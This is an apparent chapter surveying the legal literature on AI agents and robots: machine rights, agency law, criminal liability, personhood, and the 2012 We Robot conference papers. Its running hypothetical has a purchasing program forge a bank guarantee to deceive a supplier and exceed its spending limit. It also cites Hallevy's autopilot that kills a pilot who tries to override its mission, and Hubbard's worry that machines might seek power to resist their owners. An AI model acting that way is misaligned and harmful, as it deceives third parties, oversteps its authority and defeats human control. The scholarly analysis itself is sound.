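Another objection is that the maker owns what it makes. Solum had answered that parents do not own their children. Hubbard agreed, but he gave more weight to the maker's investment. Parents know they are raising persons, while a company that spends millions on a supercomputer expects a return. He suggested that the machine could repay the cost of producing it. A machine that cost $30 million and earned $1 million a year after upkeep could never do this at 4 per cent interest, because the interest would start at $1.2 million a year. Hubbard anticipated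 this problem in a footnote, where he wrote that repayment should not be impossible and that the company should absorb whatever the machine could not afford.

He thought a better reason for refusal was the risk that machines would replace humans as the dominant species. People could respond by keeping capable machines as slaves, stopping anyone from developing them, or destroying or "lobotomizing" existing ones. He expected all of these to be difficult in practice, and he considered destroying self-conscious machines a form of genocide.

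On the other side, Hubbard argued from principle that liberal societies base equal rights on the capacities humans share, so denying those rights to an equally capable machine merely because someone built it would be inconsistent. He also argued from prudence that countries with autonomous computers might do better economically than those without. Machines with rights would also have duties, and he considered a system of mutual duties more stable than one side dominating the other. A machine with no wish to rule might come to seek power if it had no other way to resist its owners. In the worst case, recognizing machines' rights might be part of a truce after a war.

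The argument about stability is weakest for the most dangerous machines, those that keep getting stronger. Rawls warned that a modus vivendi lasts only while both sides' interests happen to coincide, and a machine has less to lose by breaking one as it gets stronger. Sotala and Yampolskiy made much the same objection to Hanson's plan to keep the peace with AGIs through property rights. Hubbard hoped that self-interest might grow into a real sense of obligation. He also recommended designing machines with something like moral duties and empathy, which is close to the Singularity Institute's idea of Friendly AI.

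Hubbard left most civil and political rights for later, arguing that they mean little to anyone whose owner can take them away, but he listed some of the problems they would raise. A machine that lives for centuries could accumulate enormous wealth. Humans might want preference for jobs, or a right to modifications that would let them compete. Copying causes the worst problems. If every machine has a vote, 10,001 copies of one program can outvote a town of 10,000 human voters. If a program commits fraud and then copies itself, a court has to decide which copy owes the money. Hubbard thought legislators might have to restrict copying but would find such rules extremely hard to write and enforce.

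### Software that binds its owner

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White began with software that already did business for people. They described it using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system as if it had beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. A user can explain that her program "wanted" to buy before a frost without settling whether it has any experiences.

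Contract law traditionally requires an agreement between two parties, but Anna was asleep when the program ordered the beans. Most lawyers dealt with this by treating the program as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every American state adopted, recognises contracts between programs even if no person reviewed them. Under its official comments, the user of the tool is generally responsible for the result. On this view Anna owes Bruno $80,000, as if she had typed the order herself.

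Chopra and White preferred agency law because it has rules for agents who exceed their instructions. An agent has *actual* authority to do what the principal has agreed to. It has *apparent* authority if the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to think it is authorized. The program had no actual authority to spend $80,000. But Anna had let it deal with Bruno for two years, accepted two orders over the limit, and never told him about the limit. Bruno has a reasonable claim of apparent authority, although an order four times the usual size might have prompted him to call her. He would lose if she had told him about the limit. If he wins, Anna has to pay for the beans and loses $24,000.

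A judge who regards the program as a tool might also protect Anna in that last situation, by finding that Bruno knew the order was a mistake. The reasoning is awkward, though, because the program did not malfunction. Chopra and White distinguished between malfunctions, careless instructions, and a program's wrong generalisations from deals its owner accepted before. Anna's program made the last kind of error. They argued that the loss should usually fall on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort and expense. That is probably Anna, who could have told Bruno about the limit or asked her bank to block large payments.

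The main legal objection to treating programs as agents is that an agent has to be a person. According to beSpacific's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, classes computer programs as mere instruments of the people who use them. Chopra and White replied that Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet made contracts that bound their masters. A legal system can therefore have agents who are not persons, but American courts would still have to depart from the Restatement to treat programs as agents.

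The Roman example also shows how an owner's liability can be limited. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and outsiders who dealt with the slave could often recover only up to its value. Suppose Anna's program has a fund of $20,000 and she refuses to take the beans. Bruno resells them for $56,000, which is $24,000 less than the agreed price. He collects the $20,000 and bears the remaining $4,000. With a fund of $5,000, he would bear $19,000. Such a limit may encourage people to use new software, but if owners choose the amount, they also decide how much of the risk their trading partners carry.

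### What the owner knows

Agency law also treats a principal as knowing what the agent learns on the job. If Bruno tells Anna's human buyer that a shipment is contaminated, Anna cannot sell the coffee and then claim she didn't know because the buyer forgot to tell her. The outcome is less clear if Bruno sends the warning to a program.

Chopra and White's *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005) had proposed a practical definition of knowledge for this purpose, which they developed in the book. Roughly, a program knows something if the information is true, came from a reliable process, and is readily accessible to the program and usable in its work. If a warning were in the database the program consults before each order, the program would know of it, and Anna would be in the same position as if she had a human buyer. A warning in a backup file that the program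 never opens would not count.

Under the same definition, the program also knew that its letter about the forged guarantee was false, because it had Anna's bank records and used them to discover that no guarantee existed. Because it was acting for Anna in her business, the law would treat her as knowing this too. She might be liable to Bruno for fraud, although she had no idea what the program had done.

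Judges in Singapore later took a different approach. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The courts had to decide, among other things, whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake. Programs had made all the trades, so in 2020 the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and believed when he wrote B2C2's software. It found that he had no guilty knowledge, and B2C2 won.

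If a court applied that approach to Anna, it would ask what the programmer who wrote her software had in mind, and would probably find that he never thought about forged guarantees. It would then conclude that Anna did not know the letter was false, the opposite of Chopra and White's result. However, the Singapore programs followed fixed rules, and what a programmer had in mind is much less informative when the software learned its behaviour after he had finished.

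### From agent to person

Chopra and White did not need legal personhood for any of this, but it becomes useful where agency law leaves a gap. A human agent who exceeds his authority is normally personally liable to the outsider, but Anna's program has no money. If Anna had no part in making the program seem authorised, Bruno can recover from neither her nor the program.

Chopra and White distinguished dependent legal persons, such as companies and young children, who need someone else to act for them, from independent ones, such as most adults. A legislature could make a program a dependent person whenever that was convenient, much as it does with companies. To be an independent person, the program would have to understand and obey legal duties, respond to the threat of punishment, make contracts and control property. Chopra and White thought that a sufficiently capable program could meet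 these conditions, and they did not regard free will or consciousness as an insurmountable obstacle. An earlier paper, *Artificial agents*, had likewise placed the suggested marks of personhood within "a broader matrix" of practical and philosophical considerations.

Hubbard asked what people owe to a machine with the capacities of a person, whereas Chopra and White mostly asked which legal arrangement would work in practice. Under Hubbard's test, a machine could therefore be entitled to own itself even if nobody had a practical use for its freedom. Chopra and White's approach could make even a simple program a dependent person if that status made debts easier to collect.

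### Hallevy's models of criminal liability

In *I, Robot – I, Criminal* (2010), Hallevy asked whether a robot could commit a crime. Serious crimes usually require a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), which may be knowledge, intention or, for some offences, negligence. Hallevy argued that anything that meets both requirements can be guilty, whether a human, a company or a robot. A spider does not meet them, because it can bite someone but has no guilty mind. He proposed separate models for crimes that people commit through robots, crimes that people should have foreseen, and crimes that robots commit themselves.

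Under *perpetration-by-another*, the robot is an innocent instrument, and the law attributes its movements to the human who has the guilty mind. A programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the building down at night is guilty of arson, and an owner who orders a robot to attack an intruder is guilty of assault. The model does not apply to Anna because she didn't tell the program to forge the guarantee. If she had, she would be guilty of fraud.

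The *natural-probable-consequence* model covers people who should have foreseen the crime. Hallevy imagined an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back from a storm, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him. Nobody intended his death, but a careful programmer would have prevented it. The programmer may then be guilty of negligent homicide, if the legal system has such an offence.

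That condition is important for Anna because fraud normally requires knowledge or intention. Carelessness is not enough to convict her, even if any sensible owner would have expected a program under pressure to invent documents. A person who sets out to commit one crime is in a worse position. In Hallevy's example, a programmer sends a robot to rob a bank and it kills someone who resists. Hallevy argued that the programmer should be as guilty of the killing as if he had intended it. This harsh rule was developed for human accomplices. Hallevy cited Californian cases in support, but in 2018 California's legislature stopped prosecutors from using the rule to prove murder.

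Under *direct liability*, the robot itself is the offender. The act is easy to establish, since a robot that swings its arm into someone has hit them. For the guilty mind, Hallevy defined knowledge as "sensory reception of factual data and the understanding of that data". Specific intent means having an aim and acting to achieve it, and a programmer can give a robot aims. Anna's program received data about her account, processed it, and produced a letter to get Bruno to deliver. On these definitions, the program could be guilty of fraud even though Anna committed no crime.

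Hallevy assumed the point in dispute when he said that the way AI systems analyse data "parallels" human understanding. His evidence that the technology was nearly ready was also poor. Citing a website called Unexplainable.net, he reported that IBM had created an algorithm, Blue Matter, with "the thinking capabilities of a cat". IBM had in fact announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, measured by the number of simulated cells and connections. Blue Matter was a separate program for mapping the brain's connections from scans.

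Someone could defend Hallevy without claiming that robots have minds. The law firm Jones Walker describes an argument by Gervais and Nay that legal intent is "functional". Courts cannot observe anyone's thoughts, so they infer intent from conduct, and they also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds of their own. The point about inference is a fair answer to anyone who demands direct evidence of a mind. The comparison with companies is weaker, because courts usually attribute to a company the knowledge and intent of the people who work for it, and Anna's program has no employees whose intent a court could attribute to it.

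Police soon had to deal with a real purchasing program, the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project that Lagioia and Sartor (2019) used as a case in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*. Each week the artists gave the program $100 in bitcoin, and it bought a random item from an illegal online market and had it sent to their exhibition. Its purchases included ecstasy pills. In January 2015 the police seized the exhibits, but prosecutors brought no charges, and the artists got back everything except the drugs. The case required no theory of machine guilt, because the artists had sent the program to a market full of drugs and could easily have foreseen that it might buy some.

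### Punishing a program

Hallevy accepted that criminal liability is of little use without punishment. For each penalty he asked what it means for a human, what effect it would have on a robot, and what would achieve the same thing in practice. Deleting the software corresponds to the death penalty, and taking it out of use for a fixed period corresponds to prison. Community service needs little change, because the robot can work for the public. A robot could pay a fine if it had money, or work it off if it didn't.

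These equivalents copy the outward form of each punishment. Prison hurts because the prisoner loses years of a life that matters to him, but a program switched off for six months loses nothing it cares about. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto* objected that robots lack the preconditions for criminal responsibility, including consciousness. Solum had faced a similar problem with his AI trustee.

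Taking a program out of use hurts its owner. If Anna earns $3,000 a month from her program, suspending it for six months costs her $18,000. A judge could fine her the same amount without having to decide whether the program had intended anything. But on the facts Anna has committed no crime, so punishing the program punishes her without proof that she did anything wrong.

*Robot Criminals* gives a better reply, which is that a conviction publicly condemns the wrong and may comfort the victim, whether or not the robot suffers. Its argument covers only robots that can make moral decisions, act on the reasons for them and explain those reasons, so it would leave out Anna's program. It also holds that convicting a robot does not absolve its makers, trainers or owners. Hallevy agreed, since he would hold the robot directly liable in addition to any human. Bruno might get some satisfaction from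 hearing a court call the letter a fraud, though a civil judgment against Anna could give him that too and would also get him his money.

Abbott and Sarch (2019) concluded that modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would be a better answer to AI crime than punishing AI. Hallevy became more cautious in a later book, writing in the preface that perhaps no criminal liability should apply to technology yet, but that "this odd consequence is inevitable" unless lawmakers changed the basic definitions. This version of his argument is more persuasive, because if his definitions really do cover a purchasing program, that may be a reason to write better ones.

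Hallevy's models remained a common starting point. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, written for Australian barristers, called his work among the more influential in the area. But lawyers have mostly continued to look for a human to hold responsible. Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026), for example, examined the state of mind of people who use AI and the rules on committing a crime through someone else.

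Hallevy also suggested that people fear robots because they think the law does not apply to robots, and that criminal liability could reduce this fear, as it had with corporations. This might be true of household robots, but criminal liability would not help with the machines that worried AGI-risk writers, since the police can delete a program only if they can find every copy and the program cannot stop them.

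### A shield for owners

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied the same year with *Of, for, and by the people*, the strongest later case against AI personhood.

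They accepted that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, but asked whether this would serve the people the legal system already exists to protect, and thought it would not. A person harmed by an artificial legal person might have no effective way to make it pay, and humans could use it to avoid their own responsibilities.

Other legal persons have caused this kind of trouble. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. The creditors sued the governments, and in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. Anna could similarly set up her program as a legal person with $1,000 in its account and take the profit whenever it bought well. After the frost forecast, Bruno would be $24,000 short but could collect only $1,000.

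Defenders of personhood can reply that lawmakers would require a minimum amount of money or insurance, and that courts already look behind sham companies. Both measures would help, but someone would have to work out the right amount for each program and check that the program had it. The money would also have to come from the owner or the program's earnings. Making Anna liable and requiring her to insure would protect Bruno in the same way, without creating a new legal person.

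The objection does little to weaken Chopra and White's basic proposal, because a principal remains responsible for an agent. It applies mainly to their further step, in which the program becomes a person with its own debts. It also does not answer Hubbard's argument. If a machine has a life that it cares about, the owner's possible benefit from freeing it is a better reason to make the owner pay compensation than to keep the machine as property.

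At least one company has tried something like the tactic Bryson and her co-authors feared. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he took the company to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800.

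### Where the law stood in 2025 and 2026

American legislators did the opposite of what the European Parliament had suggested. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. A 2024 Utah law stops any government body, including a court, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI and a long list of other things, including land, bodies of water, plants and the weather. The lists suggest that these legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as they were about AI.

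Legislators in Ohio introduced a bill in 2025 that dealt only with AI. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient", prevent them from owning property, managing a company or marrying, and make humans responsible for the harm AI causes. The sponsors were thus trying to settle by statute whether AI is conscious. A legislature can decide what rights a machine has, but its vote is not evidence on that factual question, which Hubbard wanted to answer by observing how a machine behaved.

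Courts reached similar results by reading older statutes. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The judges noted that the Copyright Act bases the length of a copyright on the author's life and provides for the author's heirs, which makes sense only if the author is human. They did not need to decide whether a machine could be creative.

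Even if the law denies personhood to AI, Bruno still needs to know who owes him money. A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses that question more directly. It bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in a civil case, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Anna could still have a defence to a negligence claim if the program had injured someone in a way that no reasonable owner would have expected.

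## The first We Robot conference and early robot law (2011 to 2013)

Anna's coffee-buying program could lose her money but not physically hurt anyone. The lawyers who began to specialise in robots wrote mainly about machines that move around among people and can injure them. By 2011 people had bought millions of robots for their homes, mostly vacuum cleaners, and engineers were teaching more advanced robots to fold laundry and fetch things from the fridge.

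A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, founded the We Robot conference on robot law, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot*. His law school hosted the first meeting on 21 and 22 April 2012. In publicity for the conference, Froomkin suggested thinking of a robot as an iPhone with a corkscrew and a chainsaw attached.

### The call for papers and the programme

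Ryan Calo, a member of the programme committee, published the call for papers in *We Robot*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The organisers sought papers on responsibility for robots that behave in unexpected ways, licences for robots in homes, in hospitals and on roads, privacy, and the effects on workplaces. Their more unusual suggestions included who is liable if a prosthetic arm responds to a command its wearer gave unconsciously, and whether a program that gives legal advice is practising law without a licence.

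They also wanted engineers to describe what they were building. Each paper had a discussant, who criticised it for up to ten minutes. The authors then had five minutes to reply. Everyone else had read the paper beforehand and discussed it for the rest of the session.

The conference archive kept by We Robot lists twelve papers, as well as one work in progress and two presentations by robot builders. Sorted by their main subject, the papers were:

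| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Military robots | 4 |
| Whether robots are tools, agents or experts | 3 |
| Police work and interrogation | 2 |
| Companion robots and sex robots | 2 |
| Liability for physical injury | 1 |

The military papers were Oren Gross's *When Machines Kill*, Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi's *Asleep at the Switch?*, Richard O'Meara's *The Intersection* and Markus Wagner's *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*. They took up less of the discussion than their number suggests. In the timetable published by We Robot (2012), all four shared a 90-minute panel, while the one paper on injuries had 75 minutes to itself. None of the twelve titles mentions a ban on AI research or a global catastrophe.

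### Calo's limited immunity for robot makers

A year earlier, in *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) had asked whether lawsuits might stop companies from building the most useful kind of household robot. A "closed" robot has one job, runs only its manufacturer's software and is not meant to be altered. The Roomba vacuum cleaner was his main example. An "open" robot has no fixed job, runs software from anyone and has parts that other companies can replace or add to. Calo expected open robots to improve faster, because outsiders could write programs for them, as they had for personal computers.

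Computer companies had been able to sell open machines partly because courts rarely made them pay when something went wrong. If a word processor freezes and a student loses an essay, the student can't recover much from the software company. Under the economic loss doctrine, a buyer who suffers only financial loss generally has to rely on the sales contract, which usually excludes such claims. The doctrine does not apply to physical injury. People had successfully sued manufacturers over faulty navigation charts and over computers that controlled fuel in cars, but each of those products had one known purpose.

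Suppose Carla buys an open robot for her kitchen. She installs a cooking program from a small developer and a stronger gripper from another company. The robot drops a pan of hot oil on her guest Dev, whose treatment costs $200,000. Dev has to find out whether the gripper, the cooking program or the robot's own operating system was at fault. Calo thought this would often be extremely difficult.

The robot's manufacturer would also struggle to defend itself. A manufacturer can usually do so by showing that the customer misused or altered the product, but a machine with no set use is hard to misuse, and this one was designed to be altered. Dev's lawyer would probably sue the manufacturer, since it has more money than the developer. Calo also expected early buyers to include elderly and disabled people, who would get a jury's sympathy. He feared that after one or two well-publicised cases, nearly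 every serious company would switch to closed robots.

Calo therefore proposed that Congress protect manufacturers and distributors of open robots from lawsuits over what customers do with them, at least until the industry had developed its own standards. Federal law already gave similar protection to gun manufacturers when other people misused their guns, and to websites for what users posted. He also suggested insurance for robot owners, priced according to how much harm the robot could do.

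The comparison with guns is loose because the gun law covers cases in which criminals misuse a weapon that worked as designed, whereas Carla, who only wanted dinner, had no criminal purpose. Calo had a stronger argument for rejecting immunity for all robot makers, because it would remove a reason to make robots safe. His example of such immunity was a 1994 law on small planes, which he described as protecting manufacturers for eighteen years. The law in fact blocks suits over planes more than eighteen years old, so a company that sells a dangerous new plane can still be sued.

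A larger difficulty is that, according to a passage in Stanford CIS's *Robot Wars*, Calo's immunity would apply only when it was "clear" that the consumer or someone else's software controlled the robot, or that a user's modification was responsible. The manufacturer would be immune if the robot's records showed that the cooking program opened the gripper. But if nobody could tell what happened, the manufacturer would have no immunity and would face the kind of uncertain lawsuit that Calo thought would frighten investors. His proposal would work much better if open robots had to keep a record of which program was in control.

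Immunity also leaves Dev with a bill. He can sue the developer, which may have no money, or Carla, who may have done nothing wrong. Insurance would solve his problem if it covered injured guests whether or not Carla was careless, but Calo only suggested considering it. Congress would need to adopt immunity and insurance together.

The urgency rested partly on forecasts. Calo cited Honda's prediction that it would sell as many robots as cars by 2020, but it did not come close. The slow growth of household robots does not prove him wrong about lawsuits, since it was already difficult to make a robot work reliably in an ordinary kitchen.

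### Hubbard's defence of ordinary liability law

Some lawyers doubted that robots needed any special rules. *Robotics as Social and Legal Policy*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about Calo's article, mentions a friend who had dismissed the subject as "just regular old tort law". F. Patrick Hubbard, whose test for machines that might own themselves had appeared in 2011, presented a much more careful version of this argument at We Robot. In the resulting *Florida Law Review* article, *Sophisticated Robots*, Hubbard (2015) argued that existing law strikes a suitable balance between encouraging innovation and compensating people for injuries. He criticised proposals for fundamental change, which leaves little room for the immunity Calo proposed.

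Blackman (2012), in *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”*, took notes while Samir Chopra, co-author of the book on software agents, commented on the paper. The notes include a distinction between a fault in a robot's design and a fault in the code that implements it.

For a design fault, a court compares costs and benefits. Suppose Carla's robot could have had a sensor that stops it from carrying hot pans near people. Fitting the $30 sensor to 10,000 robots would cost $300,000. If it would prevent three burns like Dev's, it would save $600,000, and a robot without it probably has a defective design. If it would prevent only one, it would save $200,000, and the manufacturer has a good argument for leaving it out. For a coding fault, where the robot was designed to stop but a programming error made it continue, liability is strict, so Dev doesn't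 have to compare costs and benefits.

The design test requires estimating how often the accident would happen, which is hard for robots that learn or affect one another's behaviour. Chopra's main example was an injury caused by "emergent behavior", which appears when several robots work together, although nobody designed it into any of them. He also said it would be hard to divide the blame among companies that supplied different parts, and thought injured people might ask legislators to make proof easier.

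Another possibility was to treat the robot like an employee. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, employers pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers themselves were careful. Dev could then recover from Carla without finding out which part had failed, but Carla, an ordinary homeowner, would owe $200,000 for an accident she could not have prevented. Chopra also mentioned federal safety standards and licensing. Federal standards can override state liability law, and the agency that writes them may end up serving the industry it regulates.

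Experience with factory robots gives Hubbard some support. Calo noted hundreds of robot accidents in workplaces, including four deaths in Japan in 1984, and courts had handled such claims under ordinary products liability. But an American worker hurt by a factory robot can usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault, while Dev, as a dinner guest, cannot. The law's good record in factories may therefore owe a lot to workers' compensation, which would not cover household accidents.

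A paper at the second We Robot conference, at Stanford in 2013, advised manufacturers on working within existing liability law. Its recommendations included keeping good documentation and using industry standards, according to the robotics news site Robohub.

### Richards and Smart on metaphors

A court's ruling on Dev's claim may depend on what the court thinks a robot resembles. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, and the roboticist William Smart opened the 2012 conference with this problem in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* They defined robots as non-biological autonomous agents. They argued that lawyers should learn from cyberlaw, the law of computers and the internet, where a bad metaphor could lead to years of bad rules.

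In an older example, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1928 that federal agents who tapped a suspect's telephone had not searched his home, because they attached the wires outside and never entered. The judges thought of a search as something like a burglar coming through the door. The Court did not abandon this reasoning and protect private conversations themselves until 1967.

Richards and Smart worried about the metaphor of the robot as a person. They used the term "android fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that robots are just like people, or that having a face and arms makes a robot different in a legally important way. Engineers themselves encourage this mistake. Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* quoted the pair's observation that people in research labs call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles.

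Unpredictable behaviour makes the metaphor more tempting. Changes in temperature or light too small for a person in the room to notice, such as half a degree, can make a robot act differently, so it seems to have changed its mind. According to Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, Smart preferred to think of a robot as a "really, really fancy hammer", because people who see a mind in the machine may blame the machine.

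If a jury decides that Carla's robot was clumsy, it may pay less attention to the company that left out the heat sensor. Bryson and her co-authors later had the same worry about electronic persons. Hallevy's definitions of robot crime, which treated data processing as equivalent to human understanding, are an example of what Richards and Smart wanted lawyers to avoid.

However, the fallacy does not apply to Solum's or Hubbard's arguments, which did not rely on a machine's appearance. A metal box could pass Hubbard's test. Richards and Smart predicted that robots would remain tools "for many years", but that prediction leaves open what the law should do afterwards.

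"Tool" is a metaphor too, and it can also misplace blame. When someone drops a hammer on a guest's foot, nobody sues the hammer's maker, so a judge who took Smart's comparison literally might decide that Carla should pay. Burkert's 2014 review of the paper, *About Fallacies*, applied its argument to cyberlaw scholars and asked whether they should have spent longer discussing their metaphors before using them to shape policy.

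### Darling on protecting social robots

Kate Darling, of the MIT Media Lab, accepted that people treat some robots as though they were alive and asked whether the law might respond. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she suggested limited protection for robotic companions, modelled on laws against animal abuse. In a longer abstract, reprinted in *Silicon Rights* (2012), she called legal debate about robots with human-like thoughts or feelings premature. Her proposal was about the people who own robotic companions, so it did not depend on robots having such thoughts or feelings.

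One of Darling's arguments is that if a society protects animals because people are attached to them, regardless of what the animals can feel, the same reason could apply to robots. She used Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur that squirms and whimpers, to show how strong the attachment can be. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) mentions a workshop at which she asked people to torture Pleos, and many of them balked. The workshop wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is good evidence that people can feel bad about hitting a toy.

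Attachment alone is a weak argument for new law. People are also attached to teddy bears and old cars, and property law already punishes a stranger who destroys them. Animal abuse laws go further by restricting the owner. A robot abuse law would similarly bar people from smashing their own Pleos, even in private, and that requires a better reason than someone else's fondness for Pleos.

Darling's other argument drew on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people who are cruel to animals become crueller to other people. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Social Robots May Gain Legal Rights, Says MIT Researcher*, she extended this to robots and suggested that protecting them might encourage people, particularly children, to behave well. Her argument depends on the claim that hitting robots makes people more willing to hurt living things. Darling had no study showing this, and people had argued for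 years about a similar claim for violent video games.

Most people would also say that animal abuse is wrong because it hurts the animal. If that is the main reason for laws against it, little of the case for those laws applies to Pleo. This objection does not refute Darling's argument, because she described what a society could do if enough people wanted it and did not claim to have proved that it should. Her proposal would not make a robot a legal person, just as cruelty laws do not make dogs legal persons.

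She noticed that companies might like the idea, because a robot with legal protection could be easier to sell. This is a reason for caution, because a company could design a toy to whimper when its owner stops paying the subscription, and a law meant to protect the owner's feelings would then help the company exploit them.

Darling and Richards and Smart, who warned against the android fallacy, disagree less than they seem to. A legislature could forbid people to torture Pleos in public and still make the manufacturer pay when a Pleo's battery catches fire. Sympathy for the robot would become a problem if it influenced the decision about the manufacturer's liability.

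### Millar and Kerr on handing over control

Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, and Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, used "relinquishment" to mean handing decisions to machines, whereas Bill Joy had used it to mean giving up dangerous research. The published version of their conference paper, *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, begins with a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", that Joy had made famous. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until people depend on the machines so heavily that they have no practical choice but to obey. Millar and Kerr thought the basic reasoning was neither far-off nor far-fetched.

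Their main example was Watson, the IBM computer that defeated the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then began adapting it to help doctors choose cancer treatments. Watson was meant to surprise its programmers, whereas a factory robot that does so has malfunctioned. The programmers could read all its code and still not predict its answers, because these depended on a huge and constantly changing collection of documents.

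Millar and Kerr proposed calling a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it does a well-defined set of tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. They called this a weak sense of the word, since they did not claim that the robot understands anything. Doctors are supposed to choose the treatment that the best evidence favours. If the evidence shows that a machine diagnoses an illness better than doctors do, the same principle seems to require them to let it make the diagnosis. Millar and Kerr called this the "normative pull" of evidence.

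The hardest cases are emergencies in which the doctor disagrees with the machine and there is no time to find out why. If the patient dies, a hospital that followed the machine can cite the machine's record, but one that followed the doctor has to explain why it ignored a more reliable system. The doctor will sometimes be right, but Millar and Kerr regarded this as moral luck, because nobody could have known beforehand when that would be.

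They imagined a robot that is right in nine cases out of ten and a doctor who is right in seven. In 100 emergencies, both might be right in 65 and both wrong in 5, with the robot alone right in 25 and the doctor alone right in 5. If the hospital always follows the robot, 90 patients get the right treatment, but only 70 do if the doctor overrules the robot whenever they disagree.

But the doctor might overrule the robot only when she is very sure. If she does this six times and is right four times, four patients gain and two lose, so 92 get the right treatment, which is more than with the robot alone. Millar and Kerr were sceptical of exceptions for "clear" cases, because experts who disagree tend to each think their own evidence is clear. But the hospital can check by recording how often she is right when she overrules the robot. Their argument defeats a general right to overrule the machine,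 but still allows a limited right supported by the same kind of evidence they demanded from the machine.

Lawsuits over these decisions would be awkward. When a patient sues over a human doctor's mistake, other doctors testify about whether the decision was reasonable. With an expert robot, perhaps nobody can explain the decision, and the hospital can say only that the robot is usually right. Products liability may not help if the robot had no defect and just gave one of its occasional wrong answers. Millar and Kerr saw a paradox, because the hospital relies on the robot out of respect for evidence but can't use evidence to justify the robot's individual decisions.

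A court could still examine how the hospital chose and supervised the robot, including whether anyone had tested it on patients like this one. That would hold a careless hospital liable but leave the patient of a careful one without compensation, as already happens when a competent doctor makes a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Millar and Kerr did not want to require every expert robot to explain its decisions, because keeping people in control this way might sacrifice much of the robots' benefit.

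They also objected to Richards and Smart's view that robots are tools, and thought that calling a machine like Watson a tool might itself become a fiction. This is partly a disagreement about words, since a hospital can own a machine and pay for the harm it does, yet still take its advice over a doctor's. But the word matters in practice, because someone who thinks of Watson as a tool may not notice how many decisions people have stopped making.

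IBM's medical ventures disappointed many hospitals, and in 2022 the company agreed to sell much of its health business. The argument does not depend on Watson's success, because it applies only once a machine has been shown to perform well. Of the arguments in these papers, it also comes closest to the fears of the AGI-risk writers. It describes people gradually losing control through a series of sensible decisions, to machines that need neither general intelligence nor goals of their own.

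One speaker at the conference, J. Storrs Hall, had written about AGI directly. His book *Beyond AI* (2007) was about machines with human-level intelligence and how they might acquire a conscience. Hall's *Machine Agency* (2012) opened the second day, and its discussant was Peter Asaro, a philosopher who worked on robots and legal responsibility. Like Hubbard, Hall had a full 75-minute session.

### A speed limit in code

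Two of the 2012 papers were about police work and interrogation. One of them, by Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, examined what happens when computers take over law enforcement from people. The following year Shay, Conti, Hartzog and John Nelson returned to We Robot with an experiment, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

They chose speeding because it looks like the easiest law to automate. A driver is either above the limit or not, and it normally makes no difference whether she meant to speed. They fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during a commute, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre described as about an hour long. They gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, and another to enforce its intent. A third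 received a detailed specification reviewed by someone with legal training.

The programs issued anything from no tickets at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The detailed specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them. Robohub reported from the conference that even a rule this simple took unexpected thought.

Programmers who all read the speed limit correctly could still write programs that issue such different numbers of tickets. If a driver goes two miles an hour over the limit on three stretches of road, for ten minutes in total, and a sensor takes a reading every second, a program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. A program that treats each stretch as an offence issues three, and one that ignores anything less than five miles an hour over the limit issues none.

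The experiment used a single commute and programmers with no legal training, and a real police department would presumably notice a total of 600 tickets before issuing them. But someone would still have to decide whether the driver should get three tickets or none. Legislators had left that decision to police officers, who rarely stop people for going two miles an hour over the limit. When a program enforces the limit, whoever writes the program or its specification makes the decision, and drivers may never learn who that was.

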